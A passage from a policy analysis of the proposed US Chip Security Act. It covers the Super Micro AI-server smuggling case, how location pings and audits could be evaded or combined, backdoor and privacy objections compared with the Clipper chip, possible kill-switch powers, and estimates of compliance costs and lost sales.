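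Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, according to the indictment (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Sun allegedly supplied photos and videos of staged servers to an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense (Scannell, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, 2026).

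The staged servers were "dummies", or non-working replicas. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of them, including for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas in a warehouse, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

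On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and an investigation led by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme (Gerut (2026), *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Singapore is also investigating, and its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November of limited cooperation from Super Micro, which says it has been responsive (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer*).

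The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after the indictment, which had given the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven, and prosecutors describe the December staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection. Still, the case makes it hard to treat audits as the safe alternative to technology, because an auditor who counted boxes and compared serial numbers could have found that everything matched. Gerut notes that an internal Super Micro investigation reviewed 11 export transactions in 2024 and found no diversion, although the alleged scheme was already under way.

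To improve audits, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people they meet, check labels for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works. A stronger test would be to switch on a sample of servers and have the chips prove their identity cryptographically, which a replica cannot do. Surprise visits, which Rehman proposes, would give smugglers less time to prepare a warehouse.

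### Ways to defeat a ping

A dummy server has no secret key, so it cannot answer a ping. To defeat this check, a smuggler has to make a chip in China seem close to a server elsewhere, or get another device to answer for it.

Common ways to disguise a location, such as VPNs and proxies, are not much use to smugglers. They send traffic through another computer, which only adds delay. Avellar and Grunewald count added delay as a form of evasion because it can hide where a chip is, but a hidden chip fails the check if its owner has to show that it is near a permitted server.

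A private fibre link is a more serious threat if the system's operator relies on typical delays instead of the speed-of-light limit. The unsigned outline proposes estimating the maximum distance for each delay with a curve based on measurements between landmark servers, with about 95% of the observed distances falling below it. A smuggler with an exceptionally fast line might be able to keep a chip farther away than the curve indicates.

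Other attacks target the equipment. Someone might extract a chip's key, as Tee and Happel warn, or take control of landmark servers. Most AI chips cannot run the network protocol themselves, according to the outline, so the central processor in the chip's server has to relay their messages. If that processor could copy the AI chip's credentials, it could answer location checks without the chip. Secure key storage, several independent landmarks and a register of where each chip belongs would make these attacks harder.

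The H100 prototype provides little evidence of how well such defences would hold up. A small team of generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, and a determined attacker would put in more effort. Tee and Happel expect that experts would have to try repeatedly to break their fingerprinting method before anyone could call it secure. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who had cracked the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check.

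### Chips that do not answer

The simplest way to avoid a ping is to divert a chip before anyone installs it. In the Super Micro case, the servers were supposedly in storage, where they would have been switched off and unable to answer pings. Their failure to respond would not have looked suspicious until the buyer was due to switch them on, and by then the chips could have been in China for months. Commerce could narrow this gap by asking buyers for an installation date and auditing any chips not installed by then. It could also check that the buyer has somewhere to install them.

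Location checks are harder to apply to chips that are already in China. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a firmware update should in principle allow Nvidia to locate chips it has already exported. But the holder of a smuggled chip has little reason to install the update and can keep the chip off the internet. The June amendment also mainly concerns future transactions.

A physical inspection could still reveal that an older chip was missing if BIS knew where the chip was supposed to be. That would require the central record that the amendment leaves optional. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, and the evasion problem is a good argument for that.

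The Hsu case points to another gap. If a smuggler buys chips inside the United States and exports them under a false label, the chips never enter the licensing system. Nobody abroad then has a duty to verify their location, and a missing location report would not expose the smuggling because no one expects a report.

### When an imperfect check still deters

Supporters of the bill reply that a check can be useful without being foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that pings would especially deter large data-centre projects, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. IAPS expects timing checks combined with a chip registry to make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state adversaries.

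This depends on how the cost of evasion grows with the number of chips. Suppose a smuggler gains *m* from each diverted chip, pays a fixed cost *F* to set up the evasion and a further cost *c* for each chip, and has a probability *p* of getting caught and losing *L* per chip. For a consignment of *n* chips, the check deters if

*F* / *n* + *c* + *p* × *L* > *m*

Extracting keys in a laboratory takes work on every chip, so the cost per chip, *c*, stays high even in a large consignment. A software flaw may be expensive to find, but the same flaw could work on every chip, so the fixed cost per chip, *F* / *n*, shrinks as the consignment grows. The supporters' argument about scale is therefore much stronger for physical attacks than for software ones. Even for physical deception the argument has limits, because if smugglers really did stage thousands of replica servers, they were willing to spend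 a considerable amount per unit. A government may also value the chips far above their market price, so a check that deters a broker might only slow a government down.

Scale does make diversion easier to detect. If a fraction *f* of the chips at a site is missing and an auditor tests *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 10% of the chips are missing, an auditor who tests a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of noticing. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor would have to test about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. Sampling is therefore unlikely to catch a smuggler who takes a few chips from a large site. Pings are better suited to detecting small diversions because they can cover every installed chip.

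A registered chip's failure to report its location is also useful evidence. IAPS says regulators should consider chips suspicious if they never report their location or stop reporting it. Under the amendment, a smuggler could not pass the check by unplugging the chip, because a missing reply would not confirm that the chip had stayed out of China.

A chip's failure to answer a location check is weaker evidence of smuggling when many legally held chips are also silent. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1% of registered chips and none of these answer. If 0.5% of the legally held chips are also silent, about two in three silent chips are smuggled. If 20% of the legally held chips are silent, because they are still in boxes or on isolated networks, fewer than one in 20 silent chips are smuggled.

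The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents on-site audits as the option for air-gapped data centres. This is reasonable for honest operators, but a smuggler could falsely claim that a site is air-gapped if audits were easier to fool than other checks. Commerce would therefore have to decide for itself which sites qualify and inspect those more often.

### Combining the checks

Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining several checks. Pings would run continuously, occasional video inspections would confirm the results, and inspectors would visit when an export was high-risk or something looked wrong. The combination is harder to defeat because the checks have different weaknesses. Video can reveal an empty rack even if a smuggler uses a fast private line to fool the pings, and pings can expose a replica server because it cannot sign a challenge.

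Adding checks helps less if the same people can corrupt several of them. Two independent checks that each miss 30% of diversions would together miss only 9%, but if one insider could defeat both, they might miss almost 30%. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a single group supplied the false end-user documents, the leases, the photographs and the replicas, so an auditor who compared them would have found them consistent.

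Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem. As Avellar and Grunewald recount, the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspections of individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It then began to consider a wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, this would mean comparing ping and audit results with facts that somebody other than the buyer can confirm, such as payments, electricity supply and data-centre space, where a call to the landlord might have exposed a false lease.

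## Would location checks create a backdoor or expose customers' data?

Catching a careful smuggler takes several kinds of evidence about the same chips, and honest customers have to provide that evidence too. Some of them may not want an American company or agency to know where their chips are. They may also fear that a channel for location checks would let someone else into their hardware. These are separate concerns, because how secure a check is doesn't determine how much it reveals, but opponents of the Chip Security Act tend to combine them under the word "backdoor".

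### Nvidia's statement and the H20 inquiry

On 31 July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling it there only weeks earlier, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The regulator complained of "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and a remote shutdown function (reproduced in the security writer Schneier's 2025 *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

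Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, and on Tuesday 5 August it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. APH Networks' *Nvidia says its chips don’t have backdoors* calls the reply an obvious response to the tension between the United States and China. Nvidia posted the reply in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

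Nvidia's statement is mainly about remote control. Its processors run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as data centres, and the company argues that a built-in way to disable them would help hackers. It contrasts such a control with "defense in depth", the practice of layering safeguards so that no single failure can bring down a system. It also cites Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that governments and industry hurried to fix after researchers found them. Nvidia argues that adding a weakness on purpose would reverse that policy, and that a weakness in the hardware would be permanent.

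Nvidia doesn't mention the Chip Security Act or location verification in the statement. It comes closest when it responds to people who defended kill switches by pointing to "find my phone" and remote wiping. Nvidia replied that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. By that standard, a location check in software could be acceptable as long as it was optional for the customer.

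On the day Nvidia published the statement, however, White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios said there was discussion of software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Such changes would be closer to what China feared. Nvidia was reassuring customers about the chips it already sold, but it could not promise what Washington would ask for next. As Transformer explains, backdoors and tracking pose the same problem for Nvidia because it could lose the trust of overseas customers over either one.

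### The case against the location check itself

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a fuller argument that does concern location checks. American and allied governments, armed forces and businesses buy the same chips that smugglers want. A hacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism could learn where their sensitive systems are, and might also get in through the mechanism and disrupt or disable the chips. Older chips could keep the flaw long after newer ones were safe, which would add work for security teams that already struggle with ageing products.

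Hoefer adds that location tracking could leave a global digital footprint that reveals sensitive sites. This would be a problem even without a security breach, because the system's ordinary records would contain the sites' locations.

The June amendment to the bill exempts chips inside the United States, which addresses part of the Center's argument. But the exemption removes only the legal duty, and Nvidia might still put the same firmware on every chip of a given model because a single version is easier to maintain. An American bank's chips would then contain the location code too. Nvidia could limit the risk by leaving the function switched off until a customer abroad needed it.

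### The Clipper chip

Nvidia, the Center and CSIS all compare built-in controls on AI chips to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency had developed it to give the public strong encryption that police with a lawful wiretap could still read. This arrangement is known as key escrow because the government keeps a copy of each chip's key. Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes the design, which worked roughly like this:

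1. Two Clipper chips agreed on a session key, a temporary key for one conversation.
2. Before they could communicate, they exchanged a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which contained a copy of the session key.
3. The chip encrypted that copy with its own permanent "unit key", which the government also held.
4. Officers with a wiretap could use the unit key to recover the session key from the LEAF, and then decrypt the conversation.

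Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the flaw that made the chip notorious and described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). A receiving chip could not tell whether a LEAF contained the right session key. It tested only a 16-bit checksum, a short number meant to reveal errors, so a made-up LEAF would pass about once in 65,536 (2^16) attempts. Blaze programmed a device to try false LEAFs until one passed, which would let two people use the chip's strong encryption while the police recovered a useless key.

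Blaze found a flaw that let users stop the police from listening to their calls. It did not let outsiders listen in, so the Center nearly reverses the finding when it describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. The flaw is better evidence that users can evade a government check than that a check lets intruders in. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body, replied to Blaze's finding that Clipper still met its basic design objective and that nobody had to use it (NIST (1994)).

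Clipper's critics had a security argument that didn't depend on Blaze's attack. The government's store of unit keys would have been a tempting target, since a thief or a corrupt official could have used it to decrypt many people's conversations. The cipher was also classified, so outside experts could not examine it freely. Most customers avoided Clipper, and only one commercial phone ever contained the chip, according to the Center. The project lost political support and had ended by 1996.

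Because Clipper was voluntary, buyers could reject it and still buy American phones. If location checks were mandatory, a foreign buyer of AI chips could avoid them only by buying from a non-American company, which is why the industry connects this objection to lost sales.

### How far the comparison holds

Clipper was designed to give the government access to the content of communications, whereas a ping shows a landmark server's operator which chip replied and how far away it could be. The operator cannot use the ping to read the customer's data, identify the model being trained or change the chip's settings. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that a delay-based check would reveal nothing about what the customer was doing with the chip.

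A ping also isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because the owner would know about it and could block the messages at the data centre's firewall, although the chip would then fail the check. The owner could stop a reply from leaving the building but must not be able to control its contents, or the check would be worthless. The CAIS Action Fund is therefore only partly right that the software would be "transparent and controlled by the chip's owner".

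The bill also does not guarantee transparency, since the June amendment does not require chip makers to publish the code or let outsiders test it. Blaze found the weakness in Clipper's design within about a year of its introduction, which is a good reason to do both. Commerce could make independent testing a condition of accepting any ping system.

### What each check would disclose

The disclosure differs a great deal between the checks that the bill would accept. Commerce has not written any rules yet, so the recipients and intervals here are partly guesses:

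| Check | What it discloses | Who would probably receive it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | Chip identity, greatest possible distance from each server, network address and time online | The operator of the landmark servers | Perhaps daily; the bill sets no interval |
| Attestation by the operator | The number of chips and the operator's control over them | Commerce, and possibly the exporter | Periodically |
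| On-site audit | The exact building, serial numbers, layout and security arrangements | The auditor, then the exporter or Commerce | Periodically, and probably less often than pings |
| Commerce's optional record | The location and current end-user of every covered chip abroad | BIS | Whenever BIS updates it |

An audit reveals more about a site than a ping does, even though the industry's security objections have focused on technology. An inspector sees the racks, the doors and the people on duty. The CAIS Action Fund says a ping locates a chip to within about 50 miles, which would usually identify the metropolitan area but not the building.

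Supporters understate what pings reveal when they talk only about distance. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) says a chip could confirm its location "without sending any additional data". But the reply still crosses a network, and its network address may identify the operator or even the site more precisely than the timing does. A relay could hide the address, but it would add delay and make the chip look farther away.

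Repeated pings also reveal changes over time. If 20,000 new chips near Johor begin answering in the same week, the operator of the servers learns that a large data centre has opened there and roughly how much computing power it has. The operator would also notice if half of them stopped answering. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and how much spare capacity they have is commercially sensitive. Less frequent pings would expose less of this, but would also give smugglers more time before anyone noticed a missing chip.

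Some customers already share more detailed data than a location check would collect. The CAIS Action Fund points out that chip operators monitor each GPU's power use and temperature, and that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. Nvidia promotes tools for this monitoring. This is a fair response to privacy objections from customers who already share such data with Nvidia, but not from those who keep all monitoring on their own premises.

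### Who would hold the data

Customers care whether the location data stays with the chip maker or goes to BIS. The CAIS Action Fund says chip makers would keep the data, with no live feed to the government, and would notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The June amendment does not guarantee this arrangement. It would let Commerce verify the ownership and location of any covered chip abroad. Commerce could also choose to keep a record, and demand information for it from anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. Even if Nvidia holds the data at first, BIS could ask for it later. Commerce might never use these powers in full, but foreign customers have to plan for the possibility.

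Commerce's record would help inspectors identify missing chips. It would also be a single list of most of the advanced American AI chips outside the United States, which a foreign intelligence service would want. The amendment extends the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act to the information, which generally protects it from public release but not from hackers.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a compromise. A single entity would know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and a third party certified by BIS would run the landmark and reporting servers. CSET recommends this to avoid conflicts of interest, but it would also mean that cloud companies that design their own AI chips, such as Google and Amazon, would not have to show Nvidia, a competitor, how many of its chips they had running.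 The third party would become another target, so certification should probably strictly limit what it stores and for how long. For most purposes, it could delete the exact timings after a chip passed and keep only the date and the result.

Some customers will not accept pings on any terms. A defence ministry may keep its chips on an air-gapped network, and opening a channel to a landmark server would weaken that isolation. CSIS warns that such "calling home" features open new routes for surveillance or sabotage. The ministry might also not want an American inspector at a secret site. Attestation may be the better option for close allies, because the June amendment lets Commerce accept it from any entity it considers reliable, which could presumably include an allied ministry.

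Data localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside a country, raise a different problem. The amendment directs Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with such laws and to be flexible where necessary. One solution would be to put a landmark server in the country, store the detailed records there and send only a pass or fail result abroad. BIS would then have to trust a server that local authorities might be able to seize or tamper with. Where BIS could not trust the server, audits would be safer.

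### Where an attacker would strike

A ping system would have several parts worth attacking, and a successful attack would have quite different consequences depending on the part.

The obvious risk is that someone extracts the chip's secret key. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia stores the key on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. Someone who extracted it could defeat the location check with a decoy, but would not normally gain access to the customer's data. The danger would be greater if the same key also proved the chip's identity for other purposes, because a criminal could then pose as a genuine chip and persuade a customer to send it confidential data. A mandate would give smugglers a reason to pay for research into extracting keys, and that research might end up harming honest customers. Nvidia could reduce this danger by using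 a separate key for location checks.

The firmware update channel is the most powerful part of the system, because an attacker who could sign false updates in Nvidia's name might disable chips or weaken their protections. The bill would not create this channel, since Nvidia already has it and needs it to repair flaws. But a mandate might limit customers' freedom to refuse an update. Some careful operators test new firmware for weeks before installing it, and Commerce would need to allow time for that.

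Landmark servers would be easier to reach because they have to be online. An attacker who took one over could record which chips reply, or send malformed messages to look for a bug in the software that receives them. The best defence is for that software to accept only a random number of fixed length and return only a signature of fixed length, which leaves few ways to misuse it and lets engineers test it thoroughly. Chip makers should also keep it separate from the firmware that controls the chip's power and memory.

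An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a more ambitious design, in which a security processor handles the whole network connection. That would make the chip less dependent on the server around it, which a smuggler controls, but it would also expose much more code to attack.

A central register of chip locations would be valuable even to an attacker with no interest in the chips, because it would show where a country was concentrating its computing power. Stealing it would not let the attacker disable anything, but the leak could not be fixed afterwards as a software flaw can.

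None of this makes a ping system unusually dangerous. Security specialists say that location verification doesn't have to compromise a chip's integrity or customers' confidentiality, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The Center is still right that every added function needs maintenance for as long as the chip is in use, and a data-centre chip may well outlast its maker's support. Once support ends, a location function that owners could remove would be safer than one that stayed on the network without updates.

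### What already exists, and what a mandate would add

Much of the technology needed for location checks already exists. Nvidia's chips prove their identity to remote parties as part of confidential computing, and the CAIS Action Fund argues that a location check would simply extend this system. Similar functions are common elsewhere. According to a primer from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Apple uses hardware to stop unauthorised apps from running on iPhones, and Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres (CNAS (2024)).

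These examples show that a chip can prove facts about itself without giving strangers access to it. They are weaker evidence that customers would accept a location check. In confidential computing, a customer checks the chip to protect its own data, often from the company that runs the data centre, and Google's checks protect Google. In a location check, somebody else tests the owner's honesty, and the owner gains little from passing except permission to keep buying. The iPhone is a closer parallel because Apple restricts what owners can do with their phones, but a customer can usually replace a phone more easily than a data centre.

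A mandate would also remove the choice that Nvidia relied on in its 2025 statement, which said that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The CAIS Action Fund leaves out the word "optional" when it quotes this statement. The omission matters because the bill would make the check compulsory, at least where Commerce chose pings.

Nvidia has since weakened its own distinction by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas cloud companies, partly to support Commerce Department audits (CBS News). If Nvidia considers this safe, compulsory location software is hard to describe as a backdoor in principle, although much still depends on how it works and who receives the data.

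### From locating chips to switching them off

Many opponents worry more about what would follow location checks. The Center pointed to section 4(b) of the original Senate bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 1705* (2025), which told the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center concluded that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. That overstated a clause about a feasibility study, but the worry had some basis because the 2025 version obliged Commerce to require any further mechanisms it judged appropriate, whereas Commerce now only has the option, as Rehman notes.

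According to the Center, a January 2024 report from RAND, a research organisation, proposed limiting chips remotely through licences that would allow only a certain amount of processing before the chip's owner had to renew them.

The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that it also opposes backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and that the bill explicitly forbids them. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second overstates what the bill does. The rule of construction in the June amendment says only that the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban, because Commerce might still claim the power to require one on its own initiative.

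Commerce might try to use one provision of the amendment to require a kill switch. Within two years of enactment, it would have to assess possible improvements to the checks, including any method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. It could then require the improvements within another two years. A court might well decide that Congress had not authorised a kill switch, given the rule of construction and a separate duty to prioritise cybersecurity when developing new requirements. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that Commerce "may not require" one.

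The word "access" also raises a privacy question. To detect illegal remote use of a chip, an inspector needs to know who the users are and perhaps what they are doing, which would be far more intrusive than a ping. The bill's first requirement covers only diversion to forbidden destinations, but the assessments before and after it also cover illegal or unauthorised access. Customers who rent out computing power therefore have reason to watch the later rules more closely than the first ones.

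The Chip Security Act would only show where chips are and would not disable diverted ones (Infobae). Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, wants to go further. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect (Newsroom America). He had already told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from booting up.

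Nvidia's argument against single points of failure is much stronger against Foster's plan, because honest companies' chips might stop working if a licence server fails. Under the Chip Security Act, some of those companies may have to explain why their chips did not respond if a landmark server fails. Licence servers would also be an obvious target for an attacker who wanted to disrupt data centres around the world, and a foreign government would have to consider that Washington could refuse to renew its licences during a dispute.

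The danger depends partly on how long a licence lasts. Suppose that chips renew only on the last day of their licences, and that renewal dates are spread evenly through the year. With 90-day licences, a three-day server outage would stop about 3% of chips, and a smuggled chip whose licence nobody renewed would run for another 45 days on average. With seven-day licences, the same outage would stop about 43% of chips, but the smuggled chip would run for only another three or four days. Early renewal would protect honest owners from short outages, but not from a government that decided to withhold licences. Foster has not yet introduced a text, so it is unclear how his plan would handle this.

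Passing the Chip Security Act would make such a system somewhat easier to build. The engineer in Semiconductor Engineering suggests that a chip could measure its distance from trusted servers as it boots, and making it refuse to start if the result was wrong would then be a small technical step. Requiring chips to do this would be a larger step legally. If the current bill doesn't let Commerce order it, Congress would have to pass another law, and chip makers would have a much better security argument against that law than they have against location checks.

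## What would a mandate cost chip makers in compliance and lost sales?

Opponents of the Chip Security Act also object to its cost, often without separating compliance costs from lost sales. Compliance costs are what companies would spend on the checks, such as firmware, servers, auditors and staff. Lost sales are the business that would go elsewhere if foreign customers disliked the checks. Researchers' published cost estimates for the basic technology of a ping system are tiny for an industry that sells chips for tens of thousands of dollars each. Lost sales could cost far more, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

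### Firmware and landmark servers

Avellar and Grunewald, citing the 2024 IAPS report for both figures, put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million and that of a landmark server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The report's executive summary gives a lower total of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years.

These estimates are hard to reconcile, since even the cheapest network in Avellar and Grunewald's range would use up $1 million in about five months. They may describe different systems. IAPS distinguishes between showing that a chip is not in a restricted country and locating it anywhere in the world, and the first task probably needs fewer servers. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a system with "a dozen or more" landmarks, while Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks near places where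 the risk of diversion is high. The higher figures are safer to use.

Even those costs are small per chip. If the network served one million chips, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year would come to $2.50 to $12.50 per chip, or about 0.01% to 0.04% of the price of a $30,000 chip each year. That price is illustrative but realistic. According to Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers*, a current rack with dozens of GPUs can cost up to $3.5 million. If such a rack held 72 GPUs, that would be nearly $49,000 per GPU, including its share of the other equipment.

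The firmware estimate looks low for a finished product. A million dollars might pay three or four engineers for a year, and the code would have to withstand attacks for as long as the chips stayed in use. But Nvidia already has location software that it could build on. Even if the firmware cost ten times as much as Avellar and Grunewald expect, it would add only a one-time $10 per chip.

A smaller company would pay more per chip, because a landmark network costs much the same whether it serves a million chips or 20,000. A company with 20,000 covered chips abroad would pay $125 to $625 per chip each year to run its own network, or up to about 2% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Small chip makers therefore have a good reason to want a shared network, which CSET's proposal for a certified third party to run the servers would provide.

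### What the Congressional Budget Office counted

CBO's estimate of 1 May 2026 covers the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. CBO expects BIS to spend $12 million by 2031 on ten more employees, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress.

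CBO also found that the bill would impose a "private-sector mandate" costing less than $214 million. That figure is the 2026 threshold under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, not an upper limit on the industry's compliance costs. The act requires CBO to tell Congress when a bill would impose large costs on companies or on state and local governments.

Under that law, the conditions of an export licence do not count as a mandate. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, and BIS does not have to grant one. CBO therefore treats any new condition for getting or keeping a licence as a term of that permission, however expensive it is to meet. If BIS required a ping system, monthly audits and a staff of investigators as licence conditions, none of that spending would count towards the $214 million.

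CBO did count the cost of a much smaller duty. The bill would require companies that take part in making, selling or transferring AI chips, but do not need a licence themselves, to give Commerce information on request. CBO expects them to have this information readily available, so providing it would cost less than the threshold. The estimate is good evidence that answering Commerce's questions would be cheap, but it does not measure what Nvidia or AMD would spend on the location checks.

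The gap has probably widened since May. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. More exports now need a licence, so more of the cost of location checks would fall outside CBO's definition. BIS will also have more applications to process, so the estimate of ten extra employees looks low.

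### Pings or inspections

The cost of compliance depends heavily on which checks Commerce chooses. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ping-based verification with physical inspections in a cost-benefit analysis that accompanied its 2026 report. According to a summary on CSET's export controls page, CSET found pings more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Cost-effectiveness depends on how much smuggling a check catches as well as how much it costs.

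Avellar and Grunewald likewise call on-site inspections "labor-intensive and costly". The cost per chip depends on the number of sites. As a rough example, suppose a million chips are spread over 200 data centres, and an auditor visits each one twice a year at $50,000 per visit, including travel, staff time and the report. The visits would cost $20 million a year, or $20 per chip. Spreading the same chips over 2,000 smaller sites would raise this to $200 per chip. A ping system's cost depends much less on the number of sites. Visiting only ten of the 200 large sites once a year would cost $500,000, so a few inspections would add little to the cost of a ping system.

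Commerce would also need enough auditors. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit independent firms, but no accreditation system exists yet. If Commerce relied on audits from the first day, exporters might have to compete for a few qualified auditors, which could push the price of a visit well above normal.

Asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips would avoid most of the travel. Avellar and Grunewald think it might also be cheaper for the owner than hosting inspectors, and BIS could lend owners substitutes from a reserve stock. But American embassies and consulates would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places. The method may suit older servers better than the newest ones, because removing one processor from a tightly integrated rack could mean shutting down a larger part of the machine.

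### Costs outside the published estimates

The figures for firmware and servers cover a system that needs little human attention. The table compares them with some other costs of a mandate for one million chips. The last three rows are illustrations based on assumed numbers.

| Cost | Basis | Amount per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | Estimate in Avellar and Grunewald | $2.50 to $12.50 a year |
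| Firmware | Estimate in Avellar and Grunewald | Up to $1, once |
| Investigating failed checks | 1,000 failures a day, half an hour each, at $100 an hour | About $18 a year |
| Auditing every site | 200 sites, two visits a year, $50,000 a visit | $20 a year |
| A one-month delay in delivery | $30,000 chip, with money costing 10% a year | $250, once |

Investigating failed checks could cost more than running the whole server network. Hoefer warned in 2025 that law-abiding companies would have to spend time and money dealing with unproven systems, unclear rules and false positives, but did not estimate how much. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, presents it as an advantage that companies, rather than the government, would have to prove where their chips are.

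Investigating failures could also cost much less than the table shows. Many failures would come in groups, because one broken network link can cut off thousands of chips at the same site, and a single explanation would cover all of them. Software could repeat a failed ping before anyone looked into it. If repeated pings resolved nine failures in ten, the cost would fall to less than $2 per chip. Nobody can know the true rate until a chip maker has run the system on real customers' networks for a while, so a trial would help with budgeting as well as security.

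Air-gapped sites cannot answer pings, but a different technique, described in Semiconductor Engineering, might make them cheaper to inspect. Neighbouring systems continually confirm that they can reach one another, which shows that they are still together but not where they are. A smuggler would therefore have to move the whole group. If the technique works on an isolated network, an inspector might be able to test a few machines and draw conclusions about the rest, which would shorten each visit.

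Older chips also raise the cost, because the June amendment covers chips that change hands abroad as well as new exports. An owner who wanted to resell five-year-old chips might need a location check for them. Nvidia could write firmware for several older generations, but it would have to develop and test each version separately. If Nvidia didn't provide firmware for a chip, the seller would have to pay for an audit, which could cost a noticeable share of the price of a small batch. The Foundation for American Innovation also expects tamper-proof hardware, which the bill does not require, to need significant further research and development.

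Delay could be the largest of these costs. If a $30,000 chip sits in a warehouse for a month while the exporter and BIS agree on an acceptable check, the delay costs $250 at a 10% annual cost of capital. That would pay for the chip's share of the landmark network for at least 20 years. The chip also loses value as newer models come out. Commerce could prevent much of this delay by publishing a list of accepted methods before the rules take effect.

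The cost of legal liability is harder to estimate. With regular checks, a seller would receive thousands of results and have to decide which were red flags. It would need lawyers and investigators, and might still face a penalty if it misjudged one. Even an honest company would have to pay for precautions against accusations that it should have noticed something earlier.

Compliance would probably still cost a small fraction of a chip's price if Commerce used pings where they worked and audits elsewhere. If failed checks and audits together cost five times as much as the top estimate for landmark servers, the total would be about $75 per chip each year, or 0.25% of a $30,000 price. The burden would be heavier for small companies, isolated sites and owners of old equipment. For Nvidia, losing customers is the more serious financial risk.

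### The argument about lost sales

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members sell products ranging from chips to cloud services, argued against a mandate in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, shortly before the House committee approved the bill. Flynn accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are. But Flynn argues that a government mandate would make foreign customers think Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology, and that Chinese companies would then advertise their own products as "tracking-free".

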